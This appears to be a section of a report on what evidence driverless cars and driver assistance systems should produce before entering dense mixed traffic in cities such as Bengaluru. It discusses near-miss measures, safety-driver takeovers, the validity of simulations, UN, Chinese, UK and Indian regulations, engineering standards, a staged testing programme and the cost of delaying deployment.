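Most near-miss measures come from traffic that keeps to lanes. In *Surrogate safety assessment in heterogeneous traffic environment prevailing in developing countries*, Kumar and Mudgal (2025) reviewed 102 studies from developing countries and found that researchers had mainly applied the measures elsewhere. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) report in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* that a time to collision calculated only from movement along the road can differ by about 20% from one that includes sideways movement, even when the time is below 1.5 seconds. They also warn that tracking errors tend to cluster where two road users are working out who goes first, which is where near misses are most likely.

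Researchers also have to decide how close two vehicles must come before an encounter counts as dangerous. *Time-to-collision analysis at modern roundabouts* calibrated thresholds of 1.58, 3.00 and 4.9 seconds at three roundabouts in one Turkish city, Izmir. Maji and Ghosh (2025), in *Analyzing Roundabout Safety under Mixed Traffic*, also conclude that thresholds need adjusting for mixed traffic. Vehicle type should matter too, since two slow scooters can pass safely at a distance that would be alarming between two trucks. *UAV-Based Road Feature Database Construction for Traffic Engineering* cites work at junctions in Taipei, Bangkok and Mumbai as an early demonstration that methods designed for cars need adapting for streams of motorcycles.

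Close encounters may be normal in dense, mixed traffic. *Evaluating Traffic Conflicts and Congestion Based on Right-Turning Driving Behaviour* (2026) analysed an hour of drone video from a junction without signals in Ahmedabad, where only 7.5% of vehicles yielded. The researchers combined post-encroachment time, which the Arizona study of delivery robots also used, with signs of sudden braking or swerving, and classified 6.25% of conflicts as critical. Counting every failure to yield as a near miss would have made the junction look far more dangerous. Requiring a sudden evasive movement helps, but it can exclude conflicts in which a rider never saw the danger and did not react. The researchers also did not check the critical conflicts against crashes.

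A near-miss measure has to pass that check before anyone can use it to estimate crashes. In a review of such models, Feudjio Tezong, Isaac Ndumbe and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic conflict-based crash estimation models*, call this property product validity and highlight the difficulties that limited data and varied traffic cause in poorer countries. The few available results are mixed:

- At four junctions without signals on Indian highways, *Defining Traffic Conflict in Nonlane-Based Traffic Conditions* combined time to collision with the sideways gap between vehicles. A model fitted to all four junctions gave an estimate close to the recorded number of crashes. Separate models gave between 244 and 532 crashes a year at each junction, far above the records, possibly because the periods of observation were short.
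- In Cameroon, Feudjio Tezong, Isaac Ndumbe and Chia Ngwah (2025), in *Application of extreme value theory models to crossing conflicts in mixed traffic*, reported promising preliminary estimates from a junction in Yaoundé. In 2026, a model that combined time to collision with the change in speed a collision would cause reproduced recorded crash numbers and severity in data from 22 junctions in Cameroon and Italy.

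Near misses can therefore predict crashes in mixed traffic when researchers fit the model to local conditions and have enough data. The results don't show that a model fitted in one city works in another without local crash records. They also concern human drivers. A cautious driverless car might have few near misses of its own while causing riders behind it to swerve, and the usual conversion from near misses to crashes would not account for those swerves.

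### Interventions by safety drivers

When a company tests with a human at the wheel, the driver prevents many of the crashes the company wants to count. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers analyse what happened after a driver takes over, to judge whether the car would otherwise have crashed. The estimated crash rate is takeovers per kilometre multiplied by the share judged to have prevented a crash, plus the crashes per kilometre that the driver failed to prevent.

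Suppose a car has 50 takeovers in 10,000 kilometres. If engineers conclude that one of them would have led to a crash, the estimated crash rate is 100 per million kilometres, and if they conclude that five would have, it is 500. In dense traffic, their conclusion may depend mostly on whether they assume that a scooter rider would have braked or swerved.

Takeovers also depend on who is in the driver's seat. A driver from Bengaluru may let the car pass a scooter with 30 centimetres to spare where a visitor would brake. If a company uses local drivers in each of two cities, it may record the same number of takeovers in both even though the risk is higher in one. Using the same drivers in both cities would remove this difference, but visitors might then interrupt manoeuvres that are normal and safe locally. Having several people review each takeover on video, without knowing which software version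 was driving, would make the judgements more consistent.

Drivers may take over less often because the software has improved or because they have come to trust it. Companies should count takeovers that prevented a collision separately from those that freed a stuck car, since a system can reduce one kind while increasing the other.

### Whether a simulation matches the street

Developers already use simulation for training, and it can also make up for a shortage of test kilometres. *Simulating the Unseen* argues that crash prediction should learn from crashes that could have happened but did not, and a simulator is one way to produce them.

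Ten billion simulated kilometres without a failure put a tight upper limit on the failure rate only in the simulator. For the result to apply to a real city, the simulator has to present situations about as often as they occur there, reproduce the errors of the car's sensors, and contain road users who react realistically. NOMAD's low collision rate in Singapore, for example, was measured in a simulation that contained no scooters.

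Small errors in simulated behaviour can cause large errors in estimated risk. Suppose simulated riders avoid the car in 99.9% of conflicts, while real riders do so in 99%. The two groups would look almost identical on video, and their average speeds and gaps might match. But the simulator would produce one collision per 1,000 conflicts, when the true number is ten.

The 3/n rule shows roughly how much real evidence would be needed to detect this. If a company observed 300 real conflicts and the rider avoided the car every time, it could conclude only that riders fail to avoid the car in at most 1% of conflicts. Supporting the simulator's figure of 0.1% would take about 3,000 conflicts without a collision. These would have to involve the driverless car, because riders may not respond to it as they do to a human driver.

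Engineers can test other parts of a simulator with less data. They could build it from recordings of some junctions, then check whether it predicts the gaps riders accept, the frequency of near misses and the number of takeovers at other junctions. A simulator that fails this check is unlikely to predict crashes well. Even if it passes, it may be wrong about the rare moment when a rider doesn't react.

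## What should be shown before deployment

No single test can show that a driving system is safe in a new city. Regulators therefore increasingly ask the manufacturer for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The main rules differ on whether a country accepts an approval from abroad and whether anyone has to test the system in local traffic, and both matter when a system moves into mixed traffic.

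| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does approval abroad count? | Must anyone test in local traffic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Passed in June, not yet in force | Generally yes, among countries that apply it | Road tests, but apparently not in each country |
| UN Global Technical Regulation 26, automated driving | Adopted in June | Each country decides | Each country decides |
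| China, driver assistance | Applies from January 2027 | No | Yes, on track and road |
| China, Levels 3 and 4 | Applies to new models from July 2027 | No | Yes, by independent testers |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, not yet fully in force | Not by itself | No fixed test, but approval is for stated locations |
| India | No approval scheme for driverless cars | No scheme | No scheme |

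### The United Nations rules

The UN's forum on vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving in late June 2026. They cover systems that do all the driving within their stated conditions, not driver assistance. A manufacturer must have audited safety procedures, test its system credibly, present structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring it after release, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) adds that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Both texts rely more on this evidence than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

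Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose members generally recognise one another's approvals. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the regulation will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of members object. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. China, India and the United States belong only to the 1998 agreement, so an approval under Regulation 185 does not bind them. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes Global Technical Regulation 26 as a framework for national regulators that sets no single performance threshold.

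If a European authority approves a car after road tests in Germany and the maker exports it to another country that applies Regulation 185, the recognition procedure does not appear to require a second set of road tests there. Switzerland asked whether a provision on authorities' competencies also covered countries that receive an approval, and Britain's representative replied that it covered only the authority that grants one. The receiving country may still control how the car operates. The EU's existing regulation on fully automated vehicles leaves member states free to regulate the vehicles' safety in traffic and in local transport services.

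In December 2025, SAE International proposed clearer wording on what the safety case must cover when a system moves to a new area, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. In April 2026, WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed that a passage of draft guidance mentioning "no new behaviours or traffic flows" should also name traffic density, types of moving road user and traffic behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). WMG argued that an operational design domain does not define traffic behaviour. The guidance is not binding, but with that wording, an assessor who followed it could not treat Chennai as equivalent to Dallas just because both have dry six-lane roads.

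Regulation 185 covers vehicles with at least four wheels, from quadricycles to trucks. It would not apply to a driverless auto-rickshaw, which has three wheels, or to a pavement robot. GlobalAutoRegs reports that UN experts concluded delivery robots and urban shuttles might need their own vehicle category.

The rules will probably change as countries gain experience with them. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, described them as the beginning of an evolving framework rather than "definitive validation of this technology". A UN task force on exchanging information about driving scenarios was due to hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026. Recordings from Chennai or Taipei would be useful, since a country with few scooters cannot easily supply scenarios involving them.

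### China's mandatory standards

China requires more testing by outsiders. Its mandatory standard for driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, combines track tests, road tests and document checks. It adds track scenarios, each with a procedure and pass conditions, to those in the UN's driver assistance rules, to suit what China's industry ministry calls the country's complex traffic. The standard applies from 1 January 2027, four weeks after Tesla began releasing V14 in China. The ministry says about 70% of new passenger cars in China had driver assistance in 2026, and more than 30% had a version that follows a navigation route.

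A second standard, GB 44721-2026, covers Levels 3 and 4. It applies to new models from 1 July 2027 and to all models a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three layers of checks. Inspectors review the company's safety organisation and audit its safety dossier, then an independent body tests the car in simulation, on a track and on the road. The scenarios reflect Chinese traffic, and the car must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver.

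*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, explains that nobody may import or sell a product that fails a mandatory standard, so approval abroad cannot replace these checks. A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law would add a test of whether an automated car obeys traffic rules. An importer's car would have to pass the test before entering the market, and the importer or manufacturer would be responsible for any violation while the system was driving. The test could identify a car that ignores turn-waiting areas or bus-lane hours, but it would be less useful for showing whether the car can cross a junction where other people ignore the rules. Tesla's V14 would be exempt because the draft treats cars with driver assistance as ordinary vehicles.

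China's national pilot guide restricts automated vehicles to limited areas of the city where they operate, and cities add their own conditions. Shanghai's measures, in force since 30 October 2026, require one remote safety officer per vehicle at first and never allow more than three vehicles per officer. If a driverless vehicle is immobilised, the company must send someone within 15 minutes. (In Wuhan in March, one passenger waited nearly two hours for help.) Some serious crashes trigger immediate suspension. Chongqing, which is built on steep hills, has legislation that covers testing on mountain roads.

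### Britain and India

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates approval of a vehicle from authorisation of its self-driving feature. The transport secretary may authorise a feature only if it can drive safely and legally in the locations and circumstances intended for it. Ministers must also publish safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. A driverless taxi service also needs a permit, which usually requires the consent of the local taxi licensing authority.

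The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. An approval under Regulation 185 could then supply much of the evidence about a car, but would not by itself authorise it to drive around London. The Act does not require a minimum distance or a fixed test in local traffic, so how much local evidence a car needs will depend on the safety principles and how strictly assessors apply them.

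India has no comparable scheme, and its government has opposed driverless cars. Nitin Gadkari, the transport minister, has repeatedly said in public since 2017 that driverless cars would take many drivers' jobs, which is his main objection. A company that showed its taxis to be safe in Bengaluru would still need a political decision about employment. However, Indian law lets the central government exempt vehicles from the Motor Vehicles Act to promote research, which could allow trials.

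Driver assistance is easier to deploy. In June 2026 India stopped requiring licences for the radio frequencies that car radar uses, and for those that vehicles use to communicate with each other and with roadside equipment. Carmakers can now fit hardware developed for other markets without making an Indian version, according to Autocar India's *India clears path for self-driving and vehicle safety technology*. This should make automatic braking cheaper in India, where it might save many lives. It also makes it easier to import a system whose braking thresholds suit American or European traffic, and the licensing change involves no test of whether the car brakes properly for a scooter that cuts in.

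### What the engineering standards add

Three standards give more detail about what a safety case should contain. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works as designed but the software fails to recognise a pushcart. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers reduce known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the system drives, and they search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. Some situations they haven't examined become common when the system moves to a new city, so the company has to resume the search.

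ISO 34502 describes how to choose and evaluate test scenarios. It groups dangers by whether they come from perception, surrounding traffic or vehicle control. Under the standard, a system should avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and that a competent, careful driver could prevent. Which collisions are foreseeable depends on the place. A scooter travelling against the flow may be very rare on a German motorway, but METEOR's annotators in Hyderabad found wrong-side driving common enough to give it a label. The standard applies only to limited-access highways, so a developer could follow it closely and still have no scenarios for a market street.

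UL 4600 covers the safety case for a vehicle that drives without human supervision. It lists many hazards and engineering practices, and a company must address each one or explain why it has not. An independent assessor checks the result. The standard does not set a pass mark or require a particular road test. Companies must also choose indicators that would reveal, after release, that one of their claims is false.

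Suppose a company claims that its taxi will rarely cause a crash behind it, because the taxi seldom brakes hard and people following it leave at least a second's gap. If the evidence for that gap comes from Phoenix, an assessor in Bengaluru should ask for local measurements. If riders behind the taxi there leave only half a second, the argument fails even though the software has not changed. The taxi's rear sensors can record how often those riders have to brake hard or swerve, which would be a suitable indicator.

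### A staged programme

None of these rules or standards sets out a complete sequence of tests for a move into mixed traffic. The programme below combines lessons from the failures described earlier, and the numbers in its examples are illustrative.

| Stage | Failure it would catch | Who should check |
|---|---|---|
| Measure local traffic | A common local situation is missing from the test plan | A university or the city's transport department |
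| Test recognition by type of road user | A good average hides missed riders or pushcarts | An independent laboratory |
| Test forecasts at unseen junctions | The software has memorised particular streets | An independent laboratory |
| Simulate road users who react | The car relies on everyone giving way, or freezes | An assessor with access to the simulator |
| Run track tests with two-wheelers and animals | The car brakes too late for a rare hazard | An accredited test centre |
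| Drive locally under supervision | The car misreads constables, carts or informal norms | Reviewers who do not work for the company |
| Release by area | Rare crashes, blocked roads or a fault across the fleet | The regulator, using police and hospital records |

The measurements should cover density, the mix of road users, sideways movement and departures from posted rules, at different times of day and in bad weather. Researchers can also estimate how much they have missed. They sort the recorded encounters into types and count the types that occurred exactly once. A method known as Good–Turing estimation then gives

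P(next encounter is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / N

The probability that a car's next encounter will be of a new type can be estimated by dividing the number of types seen only once by the total number of encounters recorded. With 40 such types in 20,000 encounters, the estimate is 0.2%. A car with 500 encounters a day would therefore meet a new type about once a day, and the company would need to record for longer or start in a smaller area.

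Each type of road user should have its own minimum recognition score, because self-training on Indian images raised the average score while recognition of motorcycles got slightly worse. The laboratory should test with images from the car's own cameras, including some taken at night, and withhold them from the company until after the test. It also needs enough examples of each type, because a detector that found all 29 pushcarts in DriveIndia's validation images could still have a true miss rate of about 10%. A further check should record how long each miss lasts and how hard the car would then have to brake.

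Forecasting tests should use junctions from which the company has never had recordings, preferably in several districts, because MTR's error in Taiwan more than doubled at new sites. The laboratory should report results for two-wheelers separately and check the forecast probabilities. If the software forecasts a 10% chance of a rider swerving in each of 1,000 cases, about 100 riders should swerve. If 300 do, the risk is three times what the planner calculated.

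In simulation, the assessor can vary the share of riders who fail to react to the car. Suppose two planners have no collisions when everyone gives way. When 2% of riders ignore the car, the first planner collides in 2% of conflicts and the second in 0.1%. The first depended entirely on riders giving way, while the second usually kept enough space to stop. The assessor should also record how long the car waits and how many people it holds up, because otherwise a car that never entered the junction would get the best result.

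On a test track, testers can repeat hazards that are too dangerous to stage in traffic. They can use a dummy scooter that cuts in from the side, a dummy rider travelling against the flow, or a soft model of a dog or cow. They should run each hazard several times, since a car that avoids it only half the time has a 3% chance of passing five times in a row. *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范 第1部分：乘用车*, a draft standard from the Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation for track tests of passenger cars, covers responses to pedestrians and non-motor vehicles and has an annex on night and unusual weather. A separate draft from the same agency covers driverless delivery vehicles.

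Supervised driving then exposes the car to situations that nobody thought to stage, such as a shopkeeper holding up a hand while a cart reverses. The company should set a minimum driving distance for each kind of traffic, because a total for the whole city could come mostly from easy roads. Reviewers should see video of every takeover and of a random sample of drives without one, in case local safety drivers don't intervene when the car passes others dangerously closely. City traffic staff should separately measure how long the car blocks junctions.

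After that, the company could open one district at a time, and the regulator should fix the stopping conditions before the service begins. Suppose local human drivers have four injury crashes per million kilometres. A fleet with the same rate would average two over 500,000 kilometres. If the regulator suspends the service at the fifth crash within that distance, this fleet has about a 5% chance of being suspended through bad luck. A fleet with three times the crash rate would average six crashes and have about a 72% chance of being suspended.

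The same rule would therefore miss the dangerous fleet more than a quarter of the time, so it needs to be paired with conditions that do not depend on many crashes. A regulator might suspend a service after one death that a careful driver would have avoided, after a repair fails, as with Waymo's construction zones, or when many cars stop at the same time. It could require the company to publish a record of each injury, blocked emergency vehicle and long stoppage, with the distance driven in each kind of traffic. Police and hospitals should be able to add incidents, because a company may never learn about a rider who fell while swerving around its car.

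After each software update, developers have to decide how many stages to repeat. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a document on AI in vehicles, a retrained model counts as a new version and needs to be validated again. Laboratories could rerun the recognition, forecasting and simulation tests within days because they already have the recordings. A change to how the car edges into traffic would also justify new track tests and more supervised driving, but a correction to the map of one street probably would not.

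### Supervised and driverless systems

A driver assistance system needs less evidence that it can handle every situation alone, but more evidence about the person in the driver's seat. In simplified form,

rate of uncorrected errors = system's error rate × share the driver fails to correct

Suppose the system makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 kilometres and the driver corrects 99% of them, so that one error goes uncorrected every 100,000 kilometres. If a new version makes a tenth as many errors, but the driver comes to trust it and corrects only 90%, the rate of uncorrected errors stays the same. Dense traffic makes correction harder because a scooter that cuts in may leave the driver less than a second to act.

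The supervised driving stage for these systems should therefore include ordinary owners, who may be tired or distracted, with a trained person beside them for safety. Testers should measure how quickly owners notice errors, how often false alarms lead them to switch features off, and whether they understand which streets the system can handle. A carmaker also has less control than a taxi operator over where its vehicles go, so if its evidence covers only expressways, the software should block the feature on market streets. A warning in the manual would work only if the owner had read it and remembered it.

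Simpler features need a shorter version of the programme. Automatic braking does not negotiate for space, so its maker could omit most of the simulation stage. The maker would still need recognition scores for two-wheelers, repeated track tests with riders who cut in, and enough local driving to count false alarms.

A driverless car must complete the whole programme and also show that it can stop safely after a failure. Under China's GB 44721-2026, a Level 4 system that can't continue should stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its own lane, depending on how severe the failure is. Assessors should test this in dense traffic, where surrounding riders may block the car's way to the roadside. They should also cut its connection, make many cars request help at once, and have police officers direct it with hand signals. The operator must show that it can find and remove a stranded car quickly,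 because there may be nobody inside who can move it.

### The cost of delay

The strongest objection to all this testing is that people die in crashes while it delays deployment. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, Kalra and Groves compared two policies for the United States. One allowed driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. They calculated deaths in hundreds of scenarios, varying how quickly the cars spread and how quickly they improved. Early release saved more lives in nearly all scenarios in the short term and in all of them in the long term. In some, the difference was hundreds of thousands of lives. One reason is that developers can use experience from cars on the road to improve the software.

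The objection seems even stronger in India, where about 500 people die on the roads every day. Suppose 1,000 driverless taxis each cover 60,000 kilometres a year on roads where human driving would result in 10 deaths per 100 million kilometres. Taxis that were 10% safer would prevent 0.6 deaths a year, so a six-month delay would mean 0.3 more deaths on average. A late start could also postpone the date when there are a million such taxis, and a six-month delay at that scale would mean 300 more deaths.

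This calculation assumes that the cars are safer in the new city, which the tests are meant to find out. Kalra and Groves compared policies for cars whose advantage over human drivers was known. A company that moves its software from Phoenix to Bengaluru has no such figure for its destination. Suppose it thinks the cars will be either 10% safer than local drivers or 50% more dangerous. Full release would then save lives on average only if the probability that they are safer is above 83%, because

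0.10 × q = 0.50 × (1 − q) when q = 0.83

If a company can halt a deployment quickly, a mistake does less damage, so a limited release is reasonable with less confidence that the system is safe. Concern about delay is therefore a good reason to run test stages in parallel, share recordings between companies and open a small area early, but a much weaker reason to skip tests, especially those that take only days.

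Driverless taxis also pose a risk to people who did not choose to use them, such as nearby scooter riders. In India, two-wheeler riders and pedestrians account for about two-thirds of road deaths, and people in cars, taxis and vans for 12.4%. If a technology halved deaths among people in cars, taxis and vans but raised deaths among riders and pedestrians by 5%, the national total would fall by almost 3%, even though the groups that account for most road deaths would be worse off. To guard against this, a regulator could require evidence that a system reduces total deaths without increasing the risk to any main group of road users.

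Existing traffic also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them, and an unsafe human driver is no fairer to a pedestrian than an unsafe machine. A regulator therefore should not demand near-perfection from driverless cars while tolerating far worse driving from people. But this supports releasing a driverless system only where it reduces the danger to those pedestrians, and a company can't show that with a record from streets that have few pedestrians.
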